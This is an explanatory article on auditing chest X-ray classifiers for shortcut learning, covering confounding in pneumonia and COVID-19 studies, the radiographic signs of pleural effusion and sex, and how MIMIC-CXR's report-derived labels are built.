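# Post-hoc audits of chest radiograph classifiers: checking learned features against the known signs of pleural effusion and sex

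## What does a post-hoc audit of a chest radiograph classifier test?

A chest radiograph classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has some condition. Developers train it on thousands of labelled images, then measure how often its answers match the labels on images they kept back. This measurement doesn't show what in the image produced an answer. A post-hoc audit examines the classifier after training to find out which image features its output depends on. In medicine, the aim is usually to compare those features with the known signs, which are the features radiologists accept as evidence of the condition.

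Pleural effusion and sex make good test cases because an auditor knows roughly what a sound classifier should depend on for each. A pleural effusion is fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and radiologists have described its appearance in detail. A patient's sex also has familiar signs on a radiograph. MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, has enough images to study either.

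### From image to probability

Inside the computer a radiograph is a grid of brightness values. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, describe the usual design. An encoder passes small filters over the grid, layer after layer, and condenses it into a list of numbers, the internal features. In DenseNet-121, a network that many chest radiograph studies share, the list has 1,024 entries. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance; training settles what they respond to. A final layer then multiplies each feature *h* by a weight *w* and adds the products and a constant:

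z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The sum *z* is the logit. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns it into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting value. This makes the logit a better scale than probability for an audit. For example, an image edit that moves the output from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds about tenfold but the probability by only 0.009.

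Training adjusts the filters and weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the labels. The standard loss has no term for where in the image the evidence lies or whether a radiologist would accept it, so any pattern that helps predict the label will lower the loss.

To summarise accuracy, developers run the classifier on held-out images, ideally from patients who are not in the training set, and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, three patients with an effusion might have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without might have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has an effusion with one who doesn't. The patient with the effusion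 has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

### Why a high AUC can hide a shortcut

In an audit, a confounder is a feature of the patient, the treatment or the image that is correlated with the label in the data but is not a sign of the condition. A classifier that relies on a confounder instead of a known sign has taken a shortcut.

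Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine. In an invented test set of 100 patients with an effusion and 100 without, 90 of those with an effusion have a bedside image, as do 10 of those without. One classifier's output depends only on whether the image was taken at the bedside. Of all the pairs made up of one patient with an effusion and one without, it ranks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% correctly and ties on another 18%. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. A second classifier's output depends only on the fluid. It flags 90 of the 100 patients with an effusion and 10 of the 100 without, so its AUC is also 0.90. A third classifier adds the two cues. If the cues vary independently among patients with the same diagnosis, the three compare as follows.

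| Test set | Depends on bedside image only | Depends on fluid only | Adds both cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Every patient has a bedside image | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation reversed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The scores in the top row do not distinguish the classifier that detects fluid from the one that detects portable machines. More test images from the same hospital would not help, since they would have the same correlation. The row also shows why training favours shortcuts. The mixture has the highest AUC, so a developer who chose by AUC would pick it.

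### The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies

Something similar happened with real data. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained pneumonia classifiers on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and held out images from Indiana University's hospitals as an external test set. The three sources had 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

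The classifier trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled AUC is higher because, at those rates of pneumonia, nearly three quarters of all positive–negative pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly, and a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the frame to mark left and right helped it do so, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

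None of this proves that the pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a cue, but a further experiment comes much closer. Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, so its estimates are imprecise (0.552 to 0.730 for the 0.641 figure). In the unmanipulated data, external performance was significantly lower than internal performance in only three of five comparisons.

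Confounding can occur even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable images of ward patients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's scanners stored images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through images by hand.

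A more extreme case came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported classifiers that detected the disease on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers from the same kind of data: 408 positive images, which other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and negative images from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The team called this worst-case confounding, and Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that it lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. On images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the classifiers lost half of their predictive performance. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive case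 did not improve the results, which ruled out two other explanations for the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues then examined what the classifiers had relied on, which made their work a full audit. Heatmaps, which mark the image regions that an attribution method scores as important, highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left–right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. To test the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's logit for COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. These results come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can change the output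 greatly, but not how often it does.

The paper also warns that external testing, the remedy recommended in the pneumonia study, can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view position (the direction of the X-ray beam) at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If such a confounder is associated with the disease in both places, a shortcut based on it will still work at the new hospital, and the external AUC will stay high.

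Device rules in late 2026 nevertheless focus mainly on performance. In the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of "spurious learnings", including classifiers that use demographic information because one group was ill more often in the training data. To address this, it recommends reporting results for each subgroup and testing on data from sites not used in development. It also recommends including "a description of features" in the technical file, but describing a design does not show what the trained classifier depends on. The recommendations are non-binding, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finalising them among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act as published in 2024 requires makers of high-risk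 systems to show accuracy and robustness and to examine their data for bias, but it does not prescribe a test of learned image features. Parliament approved amendments in June 2026 that simplify the Act but keep its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

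### The steps of an audit

An audit begins by listing the known signs and the suspected confounders. For pleural effusion, the signs include a blunted corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall, and the suspected confounders include view position, chest drains, lettering on the image and the patient's sex. The auditor should ideally write both lists before looking at any results, because almost any finding can be made to sound reasonable afterwards. For example, DeGrave and colleagues counted the diaphragm as a suspicious region because radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19, but a classifier for effusion should use evidence from that region.

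Next the auditor measures the listed features or changes them. Measuring can be as simple as computing the AUC among bedside images only, which would expose the bedside classifier in the invented example. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a related method that tests the dataset. It uses a network that responds to a single confounder, such as image sharpness, to separate the positive from the negative cases. An AUC away from 0.50 means that the dataset offers that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Finding out whether a particular classifier has taken the shortcut usually requires changing a feature, as with the exchanged markers. Some researchers change the training instead. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust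 Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to ignore view position, which improved its results at outside hospitals. This is good evidence that classifiers trained in the ordinary way use view position, but the method produces a new classifier and does not test the old one.

The auditor then measures how far the output moves, preferably in logits and against a control edit of similar size, and has to judge the result using knowledge beyond the measurement itself. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a Google system that edits one visual attribute at a time and ranks the attributes by their effect on a frozen classifier. In photographs of the eye, thicker eyeliner lowered the predicted level of haemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood. Recognising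 this effect as confounding required knowing that women wear eyeliner more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. Google left such judgements to a panel of clinicians and social scientists, and Lang and Cole-Lewis present the findings as hypotheses, not as proof of causes.

### Encoded information, used information and positive controls

Information is encoded in a classifier if someone can recover it from the internal features, and it is used if changing it changes the output. The formula for the logit shows that a classifier can encode information without using it. Suppose a classifier has only two internal features, one that tracks fluid, with a weight of 3, and one that tracks sex, with a weight of 0. Anyone can recover the patient's sex perfectly from the features, but it has no effect on the prediction.

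This matters because networks readily pick up personal attributes. Jabbour and colleagues trained networks that recognised sex from a chest radiograph with an AUC of 0.96, and age with an AUC of at least 0.90. These results show that the image contains the information, but not that a disease classifier uses it. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports a finding from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that among classifiers trained on Boston radiographs, those that best predicted demographic attributes also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This correlation suggests that the classifiers use demographic information, but some other property of the networks could explain both results. To show that a classifier uses an attribute, a test must vary the attribute while keeping the disease constant. Researchers have tried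 such tests for sex and pleural effusion.

Jabbour and colleagues came closer to such a test by controlling the training data. They skewed a training set so that heart failure was correlated with being 63 or older, then tested the classifier on patients without that correlation, where its AUC was 0.66. When they froze an encoder trained to detect pneumonia on data without the skew, and fitted only the final layer to the skewed heart failure data, the AUC was 0.84. The sample was small and the two confidence intervals barely overlap, but this difference would be expected if the first classifier had been using age.

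Audit methods also need testing, using positive controls, which are tasks whose correct signs are known in advance. Google's team ran its system on several of these before relying on it for unexpected findings. For cataract, the attributes it returned included the spoke-like opacities that eye doctors look for, and for abnormal chest radiographs they included an enlarged left ventricle. Pleural effusion and sex can also serve as positive controls for chest radiographs. If a method fails to identify fluid as a sign used by an accurate effusion classifier, its unexpected findings about other diseases deserve little trust.

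The known signs are the ones a radiologist would use, but the classifier may have reached the same accuracy another way. If an audit of an effusion classifier does not find the expected signs, either the method has failed or the classifier has taken a shortcut, and the control alone cannot show which. A planted cue gives a firmer answer because the experimenter knows exactly what the cue is and where it appears. Jabbour and colleagues also planted a confounder of this kind by processing images differently according to their label. If accuracy collapses once the cue is removed from the test images, the classifier was using it, and an audit method that does not find it has failed.

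## How do pleural effusion and sex show on a chest radiograph?

Most signs of a pleural effusion follow from how tissue absorbs X-rays and from where gravity takes the fluid. On a radiograph, tissue that absorbs much of the beam looks white and air looks nearly black. A beam that enters a material with intensity I₀ has, after *x* centimetres, the intensity

I = I₀e^(−μx)

The constant μ is larger for materials that absorb more. At the energies used for chest films, it is about 0.2 per centimetre for water, and so roughly the same for pleural fluid. Lung is mostly air and absorbs far less. An edge appears on the image only where neighbouring materials absorb differently. The diaphragm shows as a sharp line because air-filled lung rests on it. Fluid absorbs about as much as the diaphragm's muscle, so the line disappears when fluid replaces the air.

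### Fluid in an upright patient

When a patient stands, loose fluid first collects between the base of the lung and the diaphragm, as Ilsen, Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Comparative Interpretation of CT and Standard Radiography of the Pleura*. The fluid's upper surface follows the dome of the diaphragm, so on the film the diaphragm may only look slightly raised. The peak of this false diaphragm can lie too far out, near the junction of the middle and outer thirds, which is a clue that fluid is present. As more fluid collects, it fills the costophrenic recess and blunts the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. The recess is deepest at the back, and a lateral (side-on) film shows that part better than a frontal one.

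As the fluid rises, its upper edge forms a meniscus, a curve that is low in the middle and climbs towards the chest wall. Ilsen and colleagues attribute the shape partly to the lung's elastic recoil, which helps to draw fluid up around the lower lung. The rest of the effect arises because the X-ray beam passes through more fluid at the sides of the chest. Suppose the lower chest is a cylinder with a radius of 12 cm, and a layer of fluid 1 cm thick surrounds the lung. A beam through the centre crosses the layer twice and passes through 2 cm of fluid. A beam 11 cm from the centre just grazes the lung and passes through 2√(12² − 11²), or about 9.6 cm. By the formula above, the fluid lets through 67% of the central beam but only 15% of the outer one, so the layer is faint in the middle and obvious at the side.

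Larger effusions hide the diaphragm and then the border of the heart. Eventually the fluid pushes the mediastinum (the heart, windpipe and great vessels between the lungs) towards the opposite side. *Malignant Pleural Effusion* reports that a massive effusion can also turn the dome of the diaphragm upside down. Learning Radiology's *Pleural Effusions* estimates that about 2 litres will whiten one whole side of an adult's chest. A collapsed lung can also whiten one side, but it pulls the mediastinum towards itself, so the direction of the shift helps to distinguish the two.

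The usual volume thresholds come from *Pleural fluid volume estimation* (1996), which compared radiographs with CT scans taken within 24 hours. A meniscus became visible at about 50 mL on the lateral film and 200 mL on the frontal film, and it hid the diaphragm at about 500 mL. *Diagnostic accuracy of sonography for pleural effusion* instead gives 75 mL for the lateral film and 175 mL for the frontal one, while Learning Radiology gives 200 to 300 mL for blunting of the costophrenic angle on the frontal film. *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography* (Schiller, Pristoupil and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2015 update that associated a meniscus below the top of the diaphragm with roughly 100 mL and one above it with about 250 mL. These are all typical values, and Ilsen and colleagues warn that 500 mL or more can sometimes leave the angle sharp on a frontal film.

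The thresholds also apply only if the fluid can move. Adhesions between the two layers of the pleura, the membrane that lines the space, can trap it anywhere. Fluid trapped between two lobes of the lung may look like a tumour on the frontal film and appear lens-shaped on the lateral one. Radiologists call it a "vanishing tumour" because it tends to go away by itself.

### Fluid in a patient who is lying flat

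When the patient lies flat, the fluid spreads along the back of the chest and the beam crosses it face on. If 500 mL covers an area of 300 square centimetres, the layer is about 1.7 cm thick and lets through about 72% of the beam. The radiograph may show only a faint grey veil with no edge, usually denser towards the base. The lung's blood vessels remain visible through it because air still surrounds them. In pneumonia, fluid fills the air sacs, so the vessels fade into the white area.

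Pleural fluid blunts the costophrenic angle only once the layer is deep enough to reach the angle from behind. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* notes that up to a litre may collect above the diaphragm without blunting the angle. Fluid can also form a white cap over the top of the lung, which Ilsen and colleagues consider an early sign because the space there is so small.

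A veil over both lungs is harder to see than a veil over one, because there is no clearer lung to compare it with. According to *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography*, the software in digital equipment may also cancel out an even haze when it adjusts each image's brightness and contrast to fit reference settings for that part of the body. A classifier normally receives the adjusted image, so its input may lack some of the evidence.

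Studies disagree about how reliable a blunted costophrenic angle is as a sign of effusion on supine and bedside films. Emamian, Kaasbol and colleagues (1997), in *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pleural effusion on supine chest X-ray*, compared 112 films with ultrasound and listed it among the three most accurate signs, along with a whiter lung and a lost diaphragm outline. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* calls it the most frequent sign but the least specific. In *Differentiation of pleural effusions from parenchymal opacities* (2010), which compared bedside films with CT, an even haze was the most sensitive sign, while a meniscus or a cap over the lung was highly specific but often absent. Auditors should therefore not expect a sound classifier to depend on the same sign in every film. If it gives a high score to a bedside film with a sharp costophrenic angle, it may be responding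 correctly to the haze.

### How often radiographs miss an effusion

In *Advancement in pleura effusion diagnosis*, Zaki, Albaroudi and colleagues (2024) pooled 15 studies of radiographs covering 955 patients. Sensitivity was 68%, meaning that radiographs would miss about 32 of every 100 patients with an effusion. Specificity was 85%, meaning that they would wrongly suggest fluid in about 15 of every 100 patients without one. Bedside ultrasound had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

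Sensitivity varied widely around this average, with studies of patients lying flat reporting values as far apart as 39% and 82%. Some of the pooled studies used another radiograph as the reference, and in these the sensitivity averaged 93%. That figure may be too high, since both radiographs can miss the same fluid. CT is a better reference, but *Ultrasound and pleural effusions* points out that a small effusion on CT can be confused with a thickened pleura, collapsed lung or tumour.

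Larger effusions are easier to detect. In the CT comparison of bedside films, four readers examined images of 100 intensive care patients, who had 117 effusions in total. They detected 53% of small effusions, 71% of moderate ones and 92% of large ones, with a specificity of 89%. More experienced readers did no better. Of the small and moderate effusions that readers got wrong, they failed to see 55% and mistook the rest for disease of the lung itself.

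An effusion can be missed even on an upright film if the neighbouring lung is also white. *The efficacy of chest radiographs in detecting parapneumonic effusions* covers 61 patients who had both pneumonia and an effusion. Sensitivity was 86% for lateral films, 82% for PA films (back to front) and 78% for AP films (front to back), but these differences could be due to chance. Most of the missed effusions were beside a lower lobe that pneumonia had already whitened.

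Even when a reader sees an effusion, its size is hard to judge. Schiller and colleagues asked two radiologists to estimate volumes in 88 patients who had a CT scan on the same day. The radiologists' mean errors were 300 and 250 mL, when the median effusion was only 389 mL. ChatGPT 5.2, a general-purpose AI model, had a mean error of 264 mL. One radiologist's error also shifted by about 206 mL between men and women, but the other's showed no such effect. An audit that sorts images by effusion size should therefore use sizes from CT where possible.

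Commercial classifiers seem to have trouble with the same films. In a German comparison that Schiller and colleagues cite, the classifiers' sensitivity was roughly 69–91% on upright images and 63–70% on images of patients lying flat, but the study had no clearly defined reference standard. *When the Diaphragm Deceives*, however, describes a patient in whom an AI system flagged fluid on both sides, although the signs were subtle enough that many readers might have overlooked them. Ultrasound confirmed the fluid, most of it under the right lung. Without the ultrasound, an auditor could easily have mistaken the result for a false alarm or a shortcut.

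### What looks like an effusion

Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) caused most of the false alarms in the comparison of bedside films with CT, because it can look like the veil. *Reducing errors in portable chest radiography* also lists consolidation (lung whose air sacs have filled, as in pneumonia) and overlying abdominal or breast tissue as mimics. Breast tissue matters particularly here because it is also a sign of sex.

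Old scarring can permanently blunt the costophrenic angle. Ilsen and colleagues describe diffuse pleural thickening, which can follow infection, bleeding or asbestos exposure, as a smooth white band along at least a quarter of the chest wall. Unlike loose fluid, the thickening does not move when the patient changes position. Pleural plaques, the more common sign of asbestos exposure, do not affect the angle. In obese patients, fat beneath the ribs can look like thickened pleura, but it is usually symmetrical and runs from about the fourth rib to the eighth. Pleural tumours sometimes grow large enough to whiten much of one side of the chest.

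A high diaphragm may be normal. *Variation in diaphragm position and shape in adults with normal pulmonary function* reports that the diaphragm tends to sit lower in older and lighter people, and to be flatter in men and in older or heavier people. Together, the factors studied explained only about a third of the variation. A classifier that responds to a raised diaphragm could be detecting fluid beneath the lung or the patient's build.

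### The signs of sex

The breast shadow is the sign of sex most people would look for first. Breast tissue lies in front of the lower lungs and makes them look whiter, often with a curved lower border that may extend past the chest wall. How clear the shadow is depends on breast size, and so partly on age and weight. Small breasts may leave no visible border, mastectomy removes the shadow from one side, and some men have enough breast tissue or chest fat to produce a similar shadow. When a woman lies down, her breasts tend to move outwards, towards the part of the image where a radiologist looks for fluid.

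The rib cage also differs by sex. *Morphological and functional implications of sexual dimorphism in the human skeletal thorax* found that men's rib cages were on average larger than women's, wider (especially towards the bottom) and shorter, with more horizontal ribs. The average size difference was only about a tenth, so many men and women overlap. The rib cage's apparent shape also changes with how deeply the patient has breathed in.

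Men usually have larger hearts than women, roughly in proportion to their larger bodies. Radiologists normally divide the heart's width by the chest's width, which removes most of this difference. The remaining difference is a weak sign of sex, because heart disease enlarges the heart in both sexes and an AP film magnifies it. A classifier's input may also not preserve absolute size. Jabbour and colleagues, for example, resized every image so that its shorter side was 512 pixels. After such resizing, a large heart still looks large only if the original images covered the same area of the body.

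The most specialised sign of sex is the pattern of calcification in the costal cartilages, which join the ribs to the breastbone and gradually calcify from the end of puberty. *Anatomical variations and congenital anomalies of the ribs* describes the typical male pattern as a pair of lines along the edges of the cartilage and the typical female pattern as a tongue of calcium down the middle. In *Costal cartilages*, Rejtarová, Slížová and colleagues (2004) examined 1,044 chest and abdominal radiographs and found this difference in the lower ribs but not the first rib. They called it "highly predictive" of sex.

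In more recent data, the pattern looks much less decisive. In *Costal Cartilage Calcification in a Caucasian Population*, van Dam, Berzenji and colleagues (2025) graded ribs five to eight on CT scans of 662 adults. The table gives the share of ribs with each pattern in the youngest and oldest groups. The columns add up to less than 100% because some ribs could not be graded.

| Calcification | Men 18–30 | Women 18–30 | Men over 70 | Women over 70 |
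|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 37.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Edges only | 39.5% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 10.8% |
| Centre only | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Mixed | 2.2% | 22.1% | 53.7% | 76.2% |

How well each pattern of rib calcification indicates sex depends on the patient's age. If a patient is equally likely to be a man or a woman, one rib with mixed calcification raises the probability of a woman to 22.1/(22.1 + 2.2), or 91%, in patients under 31, but to only 59% in those over 70. Calcification along the edges raises the probability of a man to 56% in the younger group and 74% in the older one. Several ribs give more evidence than one, but less than they would if they were independent, because ribs in the same person tend to match.

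These figures also contradict *Radiographic identification of age and gender*, which treats central and mixed patterns as definite signs of a woman. A quarter of the male ribs that van Dam and colleagues examined had the mixed pattern. The amount of calcification may also differ between populations. Van Dam and colleagues found some in 89.6% of their patients, compared with 50.8% in an earlier study of an Asian group, though the two studies' methods were not identical. In both sexes, a CT scan shows the pattern more clearly than a radiograph, where the lungs, heart and liver lie over the cartilage.

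### How accurately people and networks recognise sex

The human results come largely from forensic work, where examiners often X-ray the breastbone and cartilages after removing them from the body. *Sex determination from chest plate roentgenograms* (1985) analyzed more than 1,100 such specimens and found that combining the cartilage pattern with four measurements of the breastbone and fourth rib identified sex with 97% to 99% accuracy.

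The cartilage pattern did far worse in *Sex determination from calcification of costal cartilages in a Scottish sample* (Middleham, Boyd and Mcdonald, 2015), which studied 41 people who had died aged 57 to 96. The patterns from the 1985 work classified 82% of the women correctly but only 41% of the men, and those of Rejtarová and colleagues classified none of the men correctly. The sample is small and elderly, but the errors fit the CT data, in which older men often have the mixed calcification that some methods count as female. After setting aside ten unsuitable specimens, Middleham and colleagues correctly classified 16 of 17 men and 12 of 14 women with a new rule based on whether the deposits looked like spongy bone or dense calcium. They had devised the rule on those same specimens, so it still needs testing on others.

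Networks use the whole image and classify sex well on ordinary radiographs. Jabbour and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.96, which is not the same as 96% accuracy. If the scores of men and women are normally distributed with equal spread, and the two groups are the same size, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to about 89% accuracy at the best threshold.

In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) reports that a network trained on NIH radiographs classified sex correctly in 95.8% of cases. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because Carloni used the same images to choose the best version of the network and to score it. When Carloni kept the features the network had learned from everyday photographs and trained only the final layer, accuracy was still 79.8%. Fairly general features of shape and texture are apparently enough to classify most cases correctly.

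Carloni then generated artificial images that produced the strongest possible response for "male" or "female", to see what the network had learned. The same technique had given recognisable results for a network trained on photographs, where the image for "llama" included the wire fences through which people photograph llamas. The images for sex were abstract and showed no breast, rib cage or cartilage that Carloni could identify. They were even more abstract for the fully trained network than for the less accurate one. An audit therefore has to test the breast shadow, the skeleton and fainter cues separately.

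### A checklist for the audit

The table expresses these signs as quantities that an auditor could measure on an image or change in an edited copy. The last column matters as much as the measurement because several signs of effusion appear in the same lower part of the image as signs of sex, so knowing which region affects a classifier's output will often not reveal which sign does. Chest drains also run through this region, and view position changes how nearly everything in the table looks.

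| Known sign | Where it lies | Possible measurement | What else affects the same region |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effusion:** blunted costophrenic angle | Lower outer corner of the lung | Angle between diaphragm and chest wall, or an automated score for a healthy recess | Pleural scarring, fat, the edge of the breast |
| Meniscus | Lower lung, rising along the chest wall | Height of the white edge at the chest wall minus its lowest height | Thickened pleura, consolidation, the lower border of the breast |
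| Hidden diaphragm | Dome at the base of the lung | Share of the dome's outline with a clear step in brightness | Collapsed or consolidated lower lobe; the heart on the left |
| False, raised diaphragm | Base of the lung | Height of the dome and sideways position of its peak | Normal variation, a shallow breath, a diaphragm that really is raised |
| Shifted mediastinum | Centre of the chest | Distance of windpipe and heart from the spine, divided by chest width | Rotation of the patient, a curved spine, collapsed lung |
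| Veil in a patient lying flat | Most of one or both lungs, densest low down | Brightness of one side against the other, and of lower lung against upper | Breast tissue, atelectasis, consolidation, image processing |
| **Sex:** breast shadow | Lower lungs, sometimes past the chest wall | Area of the shadow and step in brightness at its lower border | Veil of fluid, chest muscle and fat, implants |
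| Size and shape of the chest | Whole rib cage | Width and height in centimetres; slope of the ribs | Depth of breath, body size, cropping and resizing |
| Heart size | Centre and left of the chest | Width in centimetres, and as a share of chest width | Heart disease, AP magnification, fluid that hides the heart's border |
| Pattern of cartilage calcification | Front ends of the ribs below the first | Grade for each rib: none, edges, centre or mixed | Age, overlying organs, breast tissue, wires on the skin |

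## What does MIMIC-CXR record, and how reliable are its labels?

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 chest images from 227,835 studies done at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. A study is one examination with a single written report and usually a frontal and a lateral image. Programs derived the labels from the reports rather than the images, so an effusion label depends on what a radiologist wrote and how well a program handled the wording. Errors at either step affect both the classifier and the audit.

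### Patients, images and records

Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, describe how they built the collection. They listed everyone who had a chest radiograph in the emergency department in those years, then gathered all the chest radiographs these patients had in the hospital's system over the same period. The images therefore range from people who went home the same day to people in intensive care. There are 65,379 patients. (The online documentation of MIMIC gives 64,588, but the published training, validation and test sets add up to the larger figure.)

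MIMIC-CXR has an average of about 3.5 studies per patient, and sicker patients presumably contribute more, so an auditor should resample patients instead of images when estimating uncertainty.

About two thirds of the images are frontal. Judging by examination names, these divide almost evenly between standard PA films and portable AP films. The name doesn't always match the view taken, because some patients sent for a PA film are too ill to stand. Each image file also has a view label, but Johnson and colleagues show an example with the wrong orientation, so checking a sample by eye is worthwhile.

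To protect privacy, the MIMIC-CXR team gave each patient a random number and shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. This preserves the order of the films and the time of day, but not the season or the day of the week. Software searched the images for lettering that the X-ray equipment had written into the pixels and blacked out anything that might identify someone. Two reviewers then checked 6,900 images and found no identifying text. The software left lettering about the patient's position and some about location, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit, so the image given to a classifier can include the name of the patient's ward. Each file's header records whether the software detected lettering and where it placed black boxes, so an auditor can test both as confounders.

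MIMIC-CXR is public, but researchers must register, complete a course on research with human data and sign an agreement before using it (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database*). They agree not to share the files or try to identify anyone, and to release their code with any publication. The 2024 version added anonymous numbers for the doctors who ordered and read each study, so an auditor can check whether labels vary with the doctor who read the image.

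*MIMIC-CXR-JPG, A Large Publicly Available Database of Labeled Chest Radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) introduced a smaller version of the images that many researchers use. The conversion reduces each image to 256 brightness levels and then applies histogram equalisation, which spreads the pixels so that every level is about equally common. This keeps the ranking of the pixels from dark to bright but discards the size of the differences between them. Suppose fluid behind both lungs makes them evenly whiter, though still darker than the heart and brighter than the air around the patient. If no pixels change places in the ranking, the equalised image is the same with or without the fluid. An auditor who suspects that a classifier misses this whitening should go back to the original files.

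The image release has no field for sex, age or race. Researchers usually take these from MIMIC-IV, a companion dataset of the hospital's electronic records that uses the same patient numbers. De-identification shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so researchers can still work out the patient's age at each film. MIMIC-IV lists race by hospital admission, so a patient may have different entries for different admissions, or none.

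The sex field, named "gender", holds a single M or F for each patient. It is an administrative entry, not a measurement of anatomy or chromosomes, and it does not separate sex from gender identity. This makes no difference for most patients, but for a transgender patient, or after a clerical error, the entry may not match the breast shadow or rib cage on the film. When a sex classifier confidently disagrees with the entry, its prediction may therefore still match the patient's anatomy.

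### How a report becomes an effusion label

The public labels come from two programs, CheXpert and NegBio, which apply fixed rules to the text of the reports. (CheXpert is also the name of a dataset from Stanford, where the program originated.) For example, a report's summary might read, "Small left pleural effusion, with no effusion on the right."

1. **Choosing the text.** Radiologists at this hospital usually describe the image under "Findings" and summarise it under "Impression". The labels come from the Impression if there is one, which is the case for 83.2% of reports. Another 12.2% have only Findings, and for the remaining 4.6% the programs use the last section.
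2. **Finding mentions.** The program compares the text with a list of phrases for effusion, including synonyms and abbreviations. Here it finds two.
3. **Classifying each mention.** Nearby words settle whether a mention is positive, negative or uncertain. Nothing qualifies "small left pleural effusion", so it is positive. The word "no" makes the other mention negative.
4. **Combining them.** One positive mention makes the whole study positive. Without one, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all the mentions are negative, so is the study.

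Small changes in wording lead to different labels. The last column shows how common each label is in MIMIC-CXR. The two programs disagreed on another 0.7% of studies.

| Invented wording | Mentions | Label | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion, with no effusion on the right | Positive, negative | Positive | 23.3% |
| Possible left pleural effusion, with no effusion on the right | Uncertain, negative | Uncertain | 2.3% |
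| No pleural effusion on either side | Negative | Negative | 11.9% |
| The heart is mildly enlarged | None | Not mentioned | About 62% |

The label does not record the side or size of the effusion. It also applies to the whole study, although the images in a study may show different things. A lateral film can show an effusion that is too small to see on a frontal film, so some frontal images must have a positive label but no visible fluid. A classifier that gives such an image a high score may be responding to something other than the known signs, but the high score will still improve its AUC.

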